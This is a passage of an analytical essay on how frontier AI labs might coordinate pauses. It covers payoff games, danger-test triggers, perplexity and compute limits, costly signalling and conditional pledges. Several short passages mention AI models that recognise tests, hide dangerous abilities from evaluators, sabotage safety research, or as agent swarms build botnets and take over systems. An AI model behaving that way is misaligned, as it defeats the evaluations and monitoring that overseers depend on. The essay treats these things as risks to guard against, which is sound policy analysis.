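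The labs may not all be playing the same game either. Carlsmith points out that someone who doesn't believe in the danger would rush whatever the others did and wouldn't want a general slowdown, so neither game describes that person's position. Zuckerberg, who implied in September that the industry had no need to slow down, may be closer to this position than Altman or Amodei are. An assurance game between OpenAI and Anthropic would not help much if Meta were close enough to the frontier to pass them both.

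The payoffs can also change over time, which is the best reason to tie a pause to signs of danger instead of a date. While a model appears harmless, continuing alone seems to be worth 5. If a test showed danger and all the labs believed the result, that value could fall below 4, because a lab that carried on would be more afraid of what it was building. The prisoner's dilemma would then become an assurance game when a pause mattered most. But dangerous abilities are often valuable too. The skill that made Anthropic hold back Mythos also made software companies want it, so a frightening result could make winning more attractive to a lab that trusted its own safeguards.

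### Where the idea came from

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The danger rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. Surprisingly, it also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, which complicates any scheme that requires labs to publish how advanced their models are.

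Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discussed factors that would make cooperation more likely in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Several correspond to numbers in the table. Labs cooperate more readily if they lose less by being cautious alone (the 0), gain less by exploiting another lab's caution (the 5 or 3) and gain more when every lab is cautious (the 4). Another factor, trust between developers, corresponds to *p*.

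### How coordinated pausing would work

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett turned this idea into a procedure. Labs test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into well-protected networks. A model "fails" if it turns out to have one. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other labs are notified and pause related work. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place. The labs resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds, and the procedure repeats at the next failure.

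The notice to other labs is the hardest step. Birch has to learn enough from it to know what to stop, but will also learn that the capability is within reach, and perhaps roughly how Alder reached it. The labs could also disagree about which work counts as "related". OpenAI in effect gave such a notice in August 2026, when it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. Under a coordinated scheme, the other labs would have had to stop any related training. No scheme existed, and a week later Anthropic said that its own most capable models required no pause.

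Deciding when Birch can restart is also difficult, because its own model may never have failed a test. Making Birch wait for Alder's repairs would give Alder control of Birch's schedule, but letting Birch resume as soon as its own model passes would make Alder bear most of the burden for having found the danger. Either rule could strain the agreement after a few months.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, each with a different weak point. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and labs face only public pressure. Its weakness is that the public can't press a lab over a failed test it hasn't heard about. The events of 2026 came closest to this version and showed the problem, since OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause only after it was over.

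In the next version, participating labs agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. If the labs are in an assurance game, where each will pause if it is confident enough that the others will too, the agreement could give them that confidence. But each lab may still decide for itself whether its model meets the conditions, and an agreement among competitors to hold back may violate antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett consider a major obstacle.

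In a stricter version, a single auditor evaluates several labs' models, and the labs all agree to pause if any model fails. Labs then no longer grade themselves, but the scheme depends on one organisation's skill and access. An error by the auditor could stop much of the industry or falsely reassure all of it. A lab that disliked the results might also leave the scheme.

In the strictest version, the law requires labs to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. Only this version would constrain a lab that sees no danger or is determined to exploit other labs' caution, because penalties can change that lab's incentives. However, laws take time to pass, and a national law doesn't apply abroad.

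### What should set off a pause

A failed danger test is a useful trigger for a pause because it concerns the harm people fear. If a model can break into a power company's network, people can see why its developer should stop without needing a theory of intelligence. But labs can test only for dangers they have thought of, and they usually test after building the model. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test is becoming less reassuring.

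The proposal OpenAI published on 30 November instead ties each new level of capability to adequate safeguards. Reaching a level would be enough to stop a lab, even if it had not caught its model doing anything alarming. OpenAI puts monitorability first because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. It also accepts that any such standard must allow for different technical approaches and that applying it will take some judgment.

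Amodei made a similar suggestion on the same day. WPXI reported that he wants to stop labs from training or releasing a model that has passed a set level of capability if its safety and security have not kept up. So the heads of two close rivals now favour the same general kind of trigger. Neither has said publicly where the first threshold should be. Their commercial interests are most likely to divide them on this, because a lab whose next model is just below a proposed limit will probably want the limit set slightly higher.

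### Perplexity as a common measure

Thresholds need a scale, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports it as log-perplexity, the average penalty a model receives for giving too low a probability to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI calculates it on text it kept out of training, in this case its own internal code.

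Pachocki published these approximate values for OpenAI's models. The middle column shows how many equally likely tokens would correspond to the same uncertainty as each value, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Equally likely options | What appeared at this level, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
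| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 2.0 | Unknown, but he expects further transformative abilities |

The differences look tiny, but Pachocki says the abilities that came with them were enormous and that nobody could have predicted which would appear at which value. He therefore wants labs to agree, before they reach the next window, on how to evaluate such models and test the arguments for their safety. He also proposes common limits that no lab would cross until it had achieved something concrete, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

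This is more specific than most proposals because it defines what would have to exist before the pause could end. Perplexity is also a practical measure, since labs already track it and know it before anyone deploys the finished model. A model might hide a skill from its testers, but hiding how well it predicts text would probably be harder, because pretraining rewards accurate prediction.

Pachocki admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss gains made after pretraining. He adds that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that no one knows how low it can go, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a limit that seems cautious could be set too late.

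For a trigger, the most serious of these gaps is probably that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although nearly three years separate them. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. An alarm based on perplexity would not have gone off as models advanced from chatting to working for hours as agents. If labs agreed to a perplexity limit, they could stop pretraining just short of it and use the freed chips for reinforcement learning.

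Others doubted the perplexity score itself. Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI held back only a small amount of text for the test. He also quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks perplexity is a much better measure for pacing than computing power alone. The employee's reason is that much of the recent acceleration came from using each chip more efficiently.

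Perplexity seems most useful as one of several triggers, and both Pachocki and OpenAI propose combining it with other measurements. Labs could use it to judge when to expect surprises. But Pachocki has not set a first limit, and OpenAI's figures apply only to OpenAI for now.

### Limits on research computing

Labs could also limit the inputs to AI research instead of measuring its outputs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes several ways for the US government to do this, and labs could adopt similar rules by agreement. One would require a lab to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In the paper's projections, the trigger for this rule is AI becoming able to fully automate software engineering.

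The publication requirement is useful because much research improves safety and capability together, and a regulator would struggle to separate them. A lab can still do capability research under the safety heading, but it has to publish the code and results, so its competitors share the benefit of work it paid for. The authors would start with a 5% minimum and raise it if the arrangement worked. They also foresee that a lab could get round the rules by stockpiling AI-generated training data before the limits took effect, or by paying an outside company to generate it and counting this as customer use. They would therefore ban labs from buying such data and from training on their customers' use of the models.

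Another option would require labs to wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it to help with AI research. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The nine-month rule should suit sceptics of recursive self-improvement, because it would slow labs only a little if AI does not speed up research much. It would slow them much more if AI speeds up research dramatically.

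These limits are easier to verify than an argument about safety, but AI Futures Project does not consider them the best system. Most of the delay from a fixed limit on research computing comes while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with safety research. Its ideal is a limit on risk itself, if a government could run it well. Independent assessors with employee-level access would examine each lab's safety case (the evidence and argument that its plans are safe enough) and estimate the chance of catastrophe. A lab above the limit would have to slow down or improve its precautions.

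The proposal's illustrative limit is about a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per lab per month. This is admittedly enormously high by ordinary standards, since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The limit comes from asking how low the United States could bring the risk while staying ahead of China, assuming that a race at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A reader or assessor who puts that chance at 5% would reach a very different limit. The safety-case approach can respond to the actual danger, but only if the assessors are competent, and it gives a government more room to punish a company it dislikes.

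On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Its five signatories wrote AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. They want the labs to negotiate the framework jointly, with terms that third parties can verify, and to work together until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. They name no test, threshold or cap. They also want legislation, but they call for a voluntary agreement because they think AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

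### What the labs would do with the time

A pause is worth having only if something improves before it ends. Amodei wrote in September that pacing must not become "an empty exercise". He wants labs to use the time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to check the training process as well as the finished model. More time would also let the public debate how people should use the technology.

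He sees the problem as urgent because he guesses that an incident like the Hugging Face attack would be much worse with better models. Within six to 12 months, he feared, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants every lab to act as though the attack had happened to it. If he is right about the timing, a joint slowdown that gave researchers the year or two he hopes for would let them work on the misalignment before agents became that capable.

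AI models may eventually do most alignment research. Carlsmith considers this automation essential because human researchers are too few and too slow. Even automated researchers, though, would need time at each stage before their successors arrive. This supports waiting for a danger point over stopping immediately, since a later pause would give researchers better models to study and work with. But a better research assistant may also be better at sabotage, so labs would have to stop while they can still check its work.

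Amodei does not say which discovery would be enough for labs to speed up again. Pachocki's monitoring milestone is easier to write into an agreement, because a lab either has a working successor to today's monitors or it doesn't. A rule that gave every lab six more months could expire before the problem is solved. But if the rule waits for a discovery, it may never end, and a lab that considers the discovery unlikely will hesitate to sign.

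### The talks of September 2026

Little is publicly known about what the labs discussed privately that autumn. The public exchange began on 12 September with an essay by Amodei. Its second step was for AI companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.

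A few days later, Altman answered that labs did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start earning public trust, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said older safety policies had focused on releasing finished models, but labs now had to make development itself safe. OpenAI had started writing safety cases before large reinforcement learning runs, and he hoped others would build on the practice. He accepted that this would slow the company down. He most clearly wanted government help in coordinating with other countries.

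The two positions are compatible, because each lab can write safety cases by itself but a shared limit on speed requires a deal. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals for such a deal that the industry had been considering, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. At the end of November, OpenAI was still complaining that it didn't know whether other labs followed comparable standards, so the talks had not yet given it the assurance that a joint pause requires. Altman has since suggested, as quoted by thezvi, that the labs discuss perplexity as part of the work on common standards they promised in the White House accord.

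### A reason not to look

An agreed trigger could make labs less willing to look for danger. If a failed test stops training for months, managers have a reason to test late, choose easy tests or leave an odd result uninvestigated. They might even train a model to hide dangerous abilities during the test.

This incentive is weaker under a joint rule than under a rule that binds one lab. If only Alder has to stop when it finds a problem, every problem it finds helps Birch. If both must stop, Alder keeps its position relative to Birch, though it still loses sales and makes itself unpopular. But under a joint rule, a lab that has fallen behind could also raise a doubtful alarm to halt the leaders while it catches up. For both reasons, someone other than the lab that ran the test should confirm the result.

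It also helps to require a safety case, because a lab that hasn't looked for dangers then has to stop for lack of evidence. Under a rule based on failed tests, it could carry on. OpenAI followed this logic with Astra in August, when it slowed development because it could not rule out a critical hacking ability. But requiring a safety case also gives the lab a motive to write a flattering one. In his response to Amodei's November essay, thezvi says he doesn't know how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to. AI Futures Project likewise expects companies to press assessors to call their models safe.

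Labs record perplexity and computing shares for their own purposes, whether or not they are looking for danger, so these measures avoid part of the problem. But they can't replace the search for danger, and Pachocki himself warns that labs may not yet be testing for the abilities that will appear in the next window. AI Futures Project suggests that when a model seems to underperform, auditors give it extra training on AI research tasks to bring out any hidden skill, and use AI tools to search the lab's records for training meant to lower its score. A lab that had deliberately avoided looking would then risk an auditor finding the danger first.

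## The case for pausing first: a costly commitment as a signal to rivals

In the assurance game, a lab pauses only if it is at least two-thirds sure its rival will too. An agreement might give it that confidence, but by December 2026 the labs had only discussed one. Some people therefore think a single lab should pause first. If it did so publicly and made a real sacrifice, its rivals would have reason to believe it wasn't simply racing, and they could hold back with less fear that it would exploit them.

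Anthropic has taken both sides of this argument. In June it wrote that a unilateral pause "accomplishes much less" than a joint one (Dawn, 2026). In November it delayed pretraining without waiting for other labs, and Amodei presented the company's new measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". Whether a rival should believe such a demonstration depends on how much Anthropic gave up to make it, and on how much a lab with worse intentions would have had to give up.

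### Why the cost matters

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can't tell productive workers, who are worth 2 to them, from unproductive ones, who are worth 1. Each unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, getting the education raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs a productive worker 0.75 and an unproductive worker 1.5, so only productive workers get it. Employers can then safely treat education as a sign of productivity, even if the courses teach nothing useful.

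So a sacrifice works as a signal only if it is greater for the people it is meant to expose, and with labs this is harder to arrange than it sounds. Alder and Birch, the two imaginary labs, each get 2 if both race and 4 if both pause. Suppose Alder pauses first, hoping that Birch will follow. If Alder is willing to cooperate and Birch follows, Alder goes from 2 to 4, a gain of 2. If Alder is a racing lab, it restarts as soon as Birch stops and gets 5, a gain of 3. A racing lab therefore has more to gain from a convincing pause than a willing lab does.

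If Birch has a 50% chance of following, a willing Alder would accept a loss of up to 1 from the opening pause, and a racing Alder up to 1.5. Birch can tell from the pause which type Alder is only if a willing Alder would lose less than 1 and a racing Alder more than 1.5. The same few weeks must therefore hurt the racing lab more than 1.5 times as much as the willing one.

A willing lab might lose less from a pause than a racing lab would. Both would lose sales and part of their lead, but the willing lab places much more value on the safety work it can do in that time. This gap would be easier to achieve if Birch could quickly detect a restart, since the racing lab would then gain less from a deceptive pause.

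The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied a similar problem between states in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Two states may both prefer peace and still arm against each other because neither can rule out that the other is aggressive. In his account, a reassuring gesture has to be big enough that an aggressive state wouldn't make it, but small enough that a peaceful state dares to make it while still unsure of the other side. For a lab, stopping all work for two days risks almost nothing, while stopping for two years risks so much that even a well-meaning lab would refuse. Because the leading American labs are usually a few months apart, a pause that meets both conditions would probably last weeks.

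### How far a pause should move a rival

Suppose Birch thinks there is a 50% chance that Alder is willing to reciprocate, and that a willing lab would pause with probability 0.8 and a racing lab with probability 0.2. Imagine 100 labs that look like Alder from the outside. Fifty are willing, and 40 of those pause. Of the 50 racing labs, 10 pause. So when Birch sees Alder pause, it should put the chance that Alder is willing at 40 in 50, or 80%. This is above the two-thirds Birch requires before it will pause too.

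Now suppose racing labs would pause with probability 0.7, perhaps because they had little choice. Then 35 racing labs pause along with the 40 willing ones, and Birch's estimate rises only to 40 in 75, or about 53%. Alder has lost the same number of weeks, but Birch has learned almost nothing and keeps training.

If Birch starts at 50%, its estimate reaches two-thirds only if a willing lab is at least twice as likely to pause as a racing one. If it starts at 20%, a willing lab has to be eight times as likely to pause. The good signal in the first example, which is four times as likely from a willing lab, would raise that 20% only to 50%. A second pause of equal quality would raise it to 80%, assuming the two pauses are independent evidence. That assumption is generous, because a racing lab that has fooled its rival with one pause may be more able to do so with another.

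Birch has learned that there is an 80% chance Alder means well, but the two-thirds threshold applies to the chance that Alder stays stopped. If a willing lab would keep its pause going four times in five, and a racing lab never would, that chance is 64%, just below the threshold.

Birch also learns something if Alder carries on. In the first example, 10 of the 50 labs that don't pause are willing, so Birch's estimate falls to 20%. Once people expect responsible labs to pause, continuing looks worse. That could push a willing lab to stop, but it would also give racing labs a reason to pause briefly for appearances, which would gradually make the signal less informative.

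This argument assumes that people interpret costs as the theory predicts. The political scientist Kai Quek tested this experimentally in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) and found a gap between senders and receivers, with receivers giving the cost of a signal less weight than they should in theory. A lab that pauses first may therefore overestimate how much the cost will impress its rivals.

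### Which pauses are convincing

The strength of the signal therefore depends mostly on how likely a racing lab would have been to do the same. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, any lab in its position would have had to secure its systems, if only to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers, so a pause after an incident is close to the weak case in the example. Rivals can still learn from whatever the lab does beyond the minimum. OpenAI's September pause, for example, covered all its most capable models, not just the one that had reached the internet, although OpenAI had no assurance that rivals were being as careful. A lab that cared only about winning might have looked for a narrower fix.

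No incident forced Anthropic to delay pretraining in November, so the delay is stronger evidence. Its share prospectus also supports the claim that caution puts it at a disadvantage. According to Tech Trenches, the risk section warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining MSCI's indexes, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the essay caused. Still, if investors reward a lab for pausing, a racing lab has a reason to pause too.

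The delay will barely postpone dangerous capabilities, but that matters less for its value as a signal than for safety. Rivals judge a pause by the commercial lead the lab gives up, so the delay can still be a fairly good signal.

James Fearon, another political scientist, distinguished two ways for a government to gain credibility in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). It sinks costs when it spends money it can't recover, whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that will hurt it only if it backs down, perhaps because voters would punish it. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this raises the risk of war because both sides may commit to positions they can't retreat from.

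A pause with a fixed end is a sunk cost. When Alder restarts after six weeks, it has already taken the loss and can race as hard as it likes. The fixed end does make the pause affordable and give rivals a deadline for deciding whether to join. To reassure them about its later conduct, Alder would have to tie its hands, for instance by promising not to start another large run until an outside assessor had approved its safeguards. Alder loses little when it makes this promise, but someone must be able to punish it for breaking its word. Voters can punish a government, but a lab would mainly face its staff, customers and investors, and perhaps the courts.

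California's frontier AI law, SB 53, supplies some of that pressure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But each lab writes its own framework, and thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one for the law alongside its better-known voluntary policy. He takes this as proof that a lab will submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real". If he is right, a court may not be able to enforce the promises that impress rivals.

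Quek later added two intermediate kinds of cost. A sender incurs instalment costs in stages, and can recover reducible costs over time, depending on what it does next. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period looks like an instalment cost, since the company waits again with every model that advances the frontier. Rivals get fresh evidence as long as the company keeps doing this, although outsiders can't easily tell when it stops.

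Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One of their cases was the first Claude. Anthropic had a working version before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back until March 2023 to avoid speeding up the race. *Decoding Intentions* treated the lost revenue as an instalment cost and the delay as a costly signal of restraint, in contrast to the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, so the comparison favoured a competitor of her own company.

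They also thought the signal had largely failed. Anthropic explained the delay in the middle of a long document on its website, where few people noticed it, and the delay couldn't reassure rivals who didn't know about it. When the document appeared, other companies were already hurrying in response to ChatGPT.

Anthropic did something similar in February 2025, on a smaller scale. Its safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, even though he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion and competitors were rushing out their own models. After nearly a week, the team decided that the model was less dangerous than feared and released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei called the decision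 "painful". Rivals didn't know about the delay, so it couldn't have reassured them. When the story came out, it was some evidence of character, because the company hadn't announced the delay to impress anyone, but Anthropic gave up little by waiting a week.

### Small steps, announced in advance

With the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that one side go first, without risking everything, by taking a series of small conciliatory steps. It announces each step beforehand, explains that the aim is to reduce tension, and invites the other side to respond with a step of its own choosing. It then carries out the step on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing, and in a way the other side can check. If the other side responds, the next step can be bigger. If it doesn't, the first side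 continues with small steps for a while, because mistrust takes time to fade. The first side keeps enough weapons throughout to defend itself.

A lab could start applying the method with a longer waiting period. Alder might announce in March that from April it will wait 30 days before using any new model in research on stronger ones, and invite Birch to offer something comparable. An outside assessor would confirm that Alder was waiting as promised. If Birch matched the step, Alder would extend the wait to 60 days and perhaps postpone a training run. If Birch did nothing for six months, Alder could return to its old schedule, having lost weeks of work at most. Alder's existing models and its ability to restart quickly would play the role of Osgood's weapons.

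Small steps suit a lab that begins with little trust in its rival, since each matched step raises that trust a little and makes the next one safer. They also limit how much a racing lab can gain by exploiting them. But a racing lab can match the early steps, which require little sacrifice, and wait to exploit a larger one. The steps must therefore grow before either side can conclude much from them, and in a field that changes every few months there may not be time for many rounds.

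The labs' pauses in 2026 broke most of Osgood's rules. The labs often disclosed a pause only when it was nearly over, and their public announcements contained no specific invitation to match it. The exchange over outside evaluators did resemble his method. Anthropic committed itself first, without conditions, and OpenAI promised to match it the same day, though by thezvi's account neither has fully kept its promise. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores is similar, since rivals could respond by publishing their own. Both steps required the labs to give up far less than a pause would, so they don't show that a rival would match a pause.

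### Staff, governments and China

Rivals' managers watch a lab that goes first, and so do workers and customers. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", relies heavily on those workers and customers. In this strategy, a company shows by example that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for talent and customers then pushes other companies to adopt it. Amodei insists that the phrase doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

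Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and thezvi adds that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care. But the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* showed that such signals have an audience, and managers can't easily replace senior researchers.

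The Race to the Top has an advantage over a reassuring signal because it doesn't require trust. A racing lab will hire outside evaluators if that helps it recruit, whatever it thinks of Anthropic's motives. But because the lab is acting out of self-interest, competition for staff will spread a practice only while labs gain more from the talent it attracts than they lose by adopting it. That may be enough to spread outside evaluation and risk reports. A lab could lose far more from a pause of several months than it would gain from a few good hires, so before pausing it would still need to believe that its rivals would hold back.

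Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, since a leading company is better able to pull others up but also accelerates the whole field. thezvi concludes that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards "the top", which he considers "woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy works to some extent from second place. A lab that paused and fell slightly behind would therefore keep some of its influence. It might also gain credibility, because a lab that is always first to release the strongest model has trouble convincing anyone that it isn't racing.

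A pause is also a signal to governments. When lab leaders asked Washington for a way to slow down, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied, "It is their company. They could just stop", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A lab that has already stopped something can answer him. It can also tell lawmakers what it has given up under the restriction and where the restriction is hard to apply. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's experience with a 14-day period should provide at least a little evidence about whether the longer one would work.

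AI Futures Project considers China the most important audience. In Lifland's response to Amodei, the group recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible "to buy time and signal seriousness to China", then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The group recommends this because it thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, while the American lead over China is much shorter.

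This is a far bigger step than delaying one company's pretraining run. An official in Beijing who saw Anthropic pause while OpenAI and Google continued would learn more about Anthropic than about American policy. Chinese observers also may not interpret the gesture as its sender intends. Two weeks after Anthropic's June essay, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the company's confidential filing for a share offering only days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. Anthropic had given up nothing by publishing its essay, so it had little evidence to counter suspicion about its motives. A pause in which American labs visibly gave up their lead would be harder to dismiss.

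### Promises that labs loosened

A lab can later weaken its commitment to pause, and Anthropic has done so. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model's dangerous capabilities outran its safeguards. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By 2025, Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to withhold a potentially dangerous model in cases where competitors had nearly caught up, Dawn reported.

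By June, investors valued the company at $965 billion. They had many reasons to, and Anthropic may have lost goodwill over the broken promise that doesn't appear in a valuation. Still, no penalty was large enough to stop the company. Rivals can reasonably conclude that a lab's published policy constrains it only weakly, and give less weight to the next policy.

A kinder interpretation is that keeping the old promise to pause regardless of what rivals did might have let a less careful lab take the lead. Admitting this openly was better than leaving the promise in place and quietly breaking it in a crisis. It also made Anthropic's position clearer, since a lab that holds back only when its close rivals do is playing the assurance game. Such a lab can still join a coordinated pause, but Birch can no longer count on Anthropic to stay stopped while others catch up, so Anthropic has become a less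 plausible candidate to pause first. The November delay partly corrects that impression, and it is better evidence than the old policy was because Anthropic lost weeks of work to it.

Other labs' rules also depend on what rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its looser framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

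Each clause makes sense by itself, because if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, one more lab's restraint protects few people and drives away that lab's customers. But when several labs have such clauses, carelessness can spread from one to the next. If Birch drops a safeguard, Alder may drop it too, and a third lab can then cite both. The least careful lab near the frontier could end up setting the standard for everyone, and that lab may have promised little to begin with. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks it compared, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI's framework had conditions for stopping a release but none for stopping development.

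A clause could also commit a lab to raise its safeguards when a rival does. Going first would then be much safer, because the first lab would know in advance that the other had committed to follow. OpenAI's requirement to announce any relaxation of its safeguards has a similar but smaller benefit, since it lets other labs object before they copy the change.

In November, Amodei added a promise that doesn't depend on rivals. He said he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi can't see why Amodei expects that he would notice if he were wrong, or stop if he noticed. Rivals have even less basis for judging the promise, because it depends only on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

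### Promising to stop if everyone does

A lab that won't pause first can still say under what conditions it would follow. Campaigners have concentrated on this request because it is a small one. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, in support of Guido Reichstadter, who was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's. Trazzi asked DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that the company would halt development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies in the West and China did the same. He saw the statement as a first step towards coordinating a later halt, and told Dazed that people often misread his request as a demand to stop the next day.

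Hassabis came close to making it four months later. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause the development of bigger models. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. He then described an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics, where the best researchers would take the last steps to human-level AI together. But he added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

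Wright called the answer "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. Suppose 95% of willing labs would make such a pledge, and so would 80% of racing labs, because they never expect to have to honour it. A pledge would then raise Birch's estimate that a lab is willing from 50% to only 54%. Campaigners may learn more from a leader's refusal, because under the same assumptions a lab that won't make even this promise has only a 20% chance of being willing.

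The group Stop The AI Race took the same request to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco, citing Hassabis's answer as a precedent. Its event page recorded 189 participants. Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reported that in June Altman called for an international body that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic published its own conditional pledge the same month. It is unclear how much the protesters influenced either. The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI* reported that Amodei had already told the Davos audience he would prefer a slower pace.

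Lawfare read Anthropic's pledge as a market leader saying it was prepared to halt its most lucrative products if competitors verifiably did the same. That is a little stronger than Anthropic's hedged wording. Tech Trenches dismissed it as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would never stop. This may well be true of a pledge that covers every rival. If the pledge named fewer rivals, its condition would be easier to meet, and Anthropic would risk more by making it.

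The pledges also have different conditions, so they could be useless even if every lab were sincere. Anthropic's depends on what developers "at or near the frontier" do. If the five leading American labs verifiably stopped while a Chinese lab nine months behind carried on, Anthropic might consider its condition met, but the pause would still be useless by Hassabis's reasoning at Davos. Labs could at least find such gaps by comparing their conditions in advance, without giving up any of their lead.

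Hassabis has since been more specific about the process. In July he proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, and a coordinated slowdown by the frontier labs if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. In September he said that Amodei's first pacing essay pointed in the right direction, though "the details need working through", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Neither statement commits DeepMind to stop anything on its own.

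A conditional pledge would be worth more if it named the rivals and the activity, set a date by which they had to respond, and let an outside assessor decide whether they had stopped. A lab that kept training after the assessor confirmed that its rivals had stopped would be breaking a promise in front of its own staff, some of whom signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Hassabis's Davos answer includes none of these details. Anthropic's pledge requires verification, but it doesn't name the other developers or specify who would judge whether they had stopped.

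## The objection that a pause hands the lead to others

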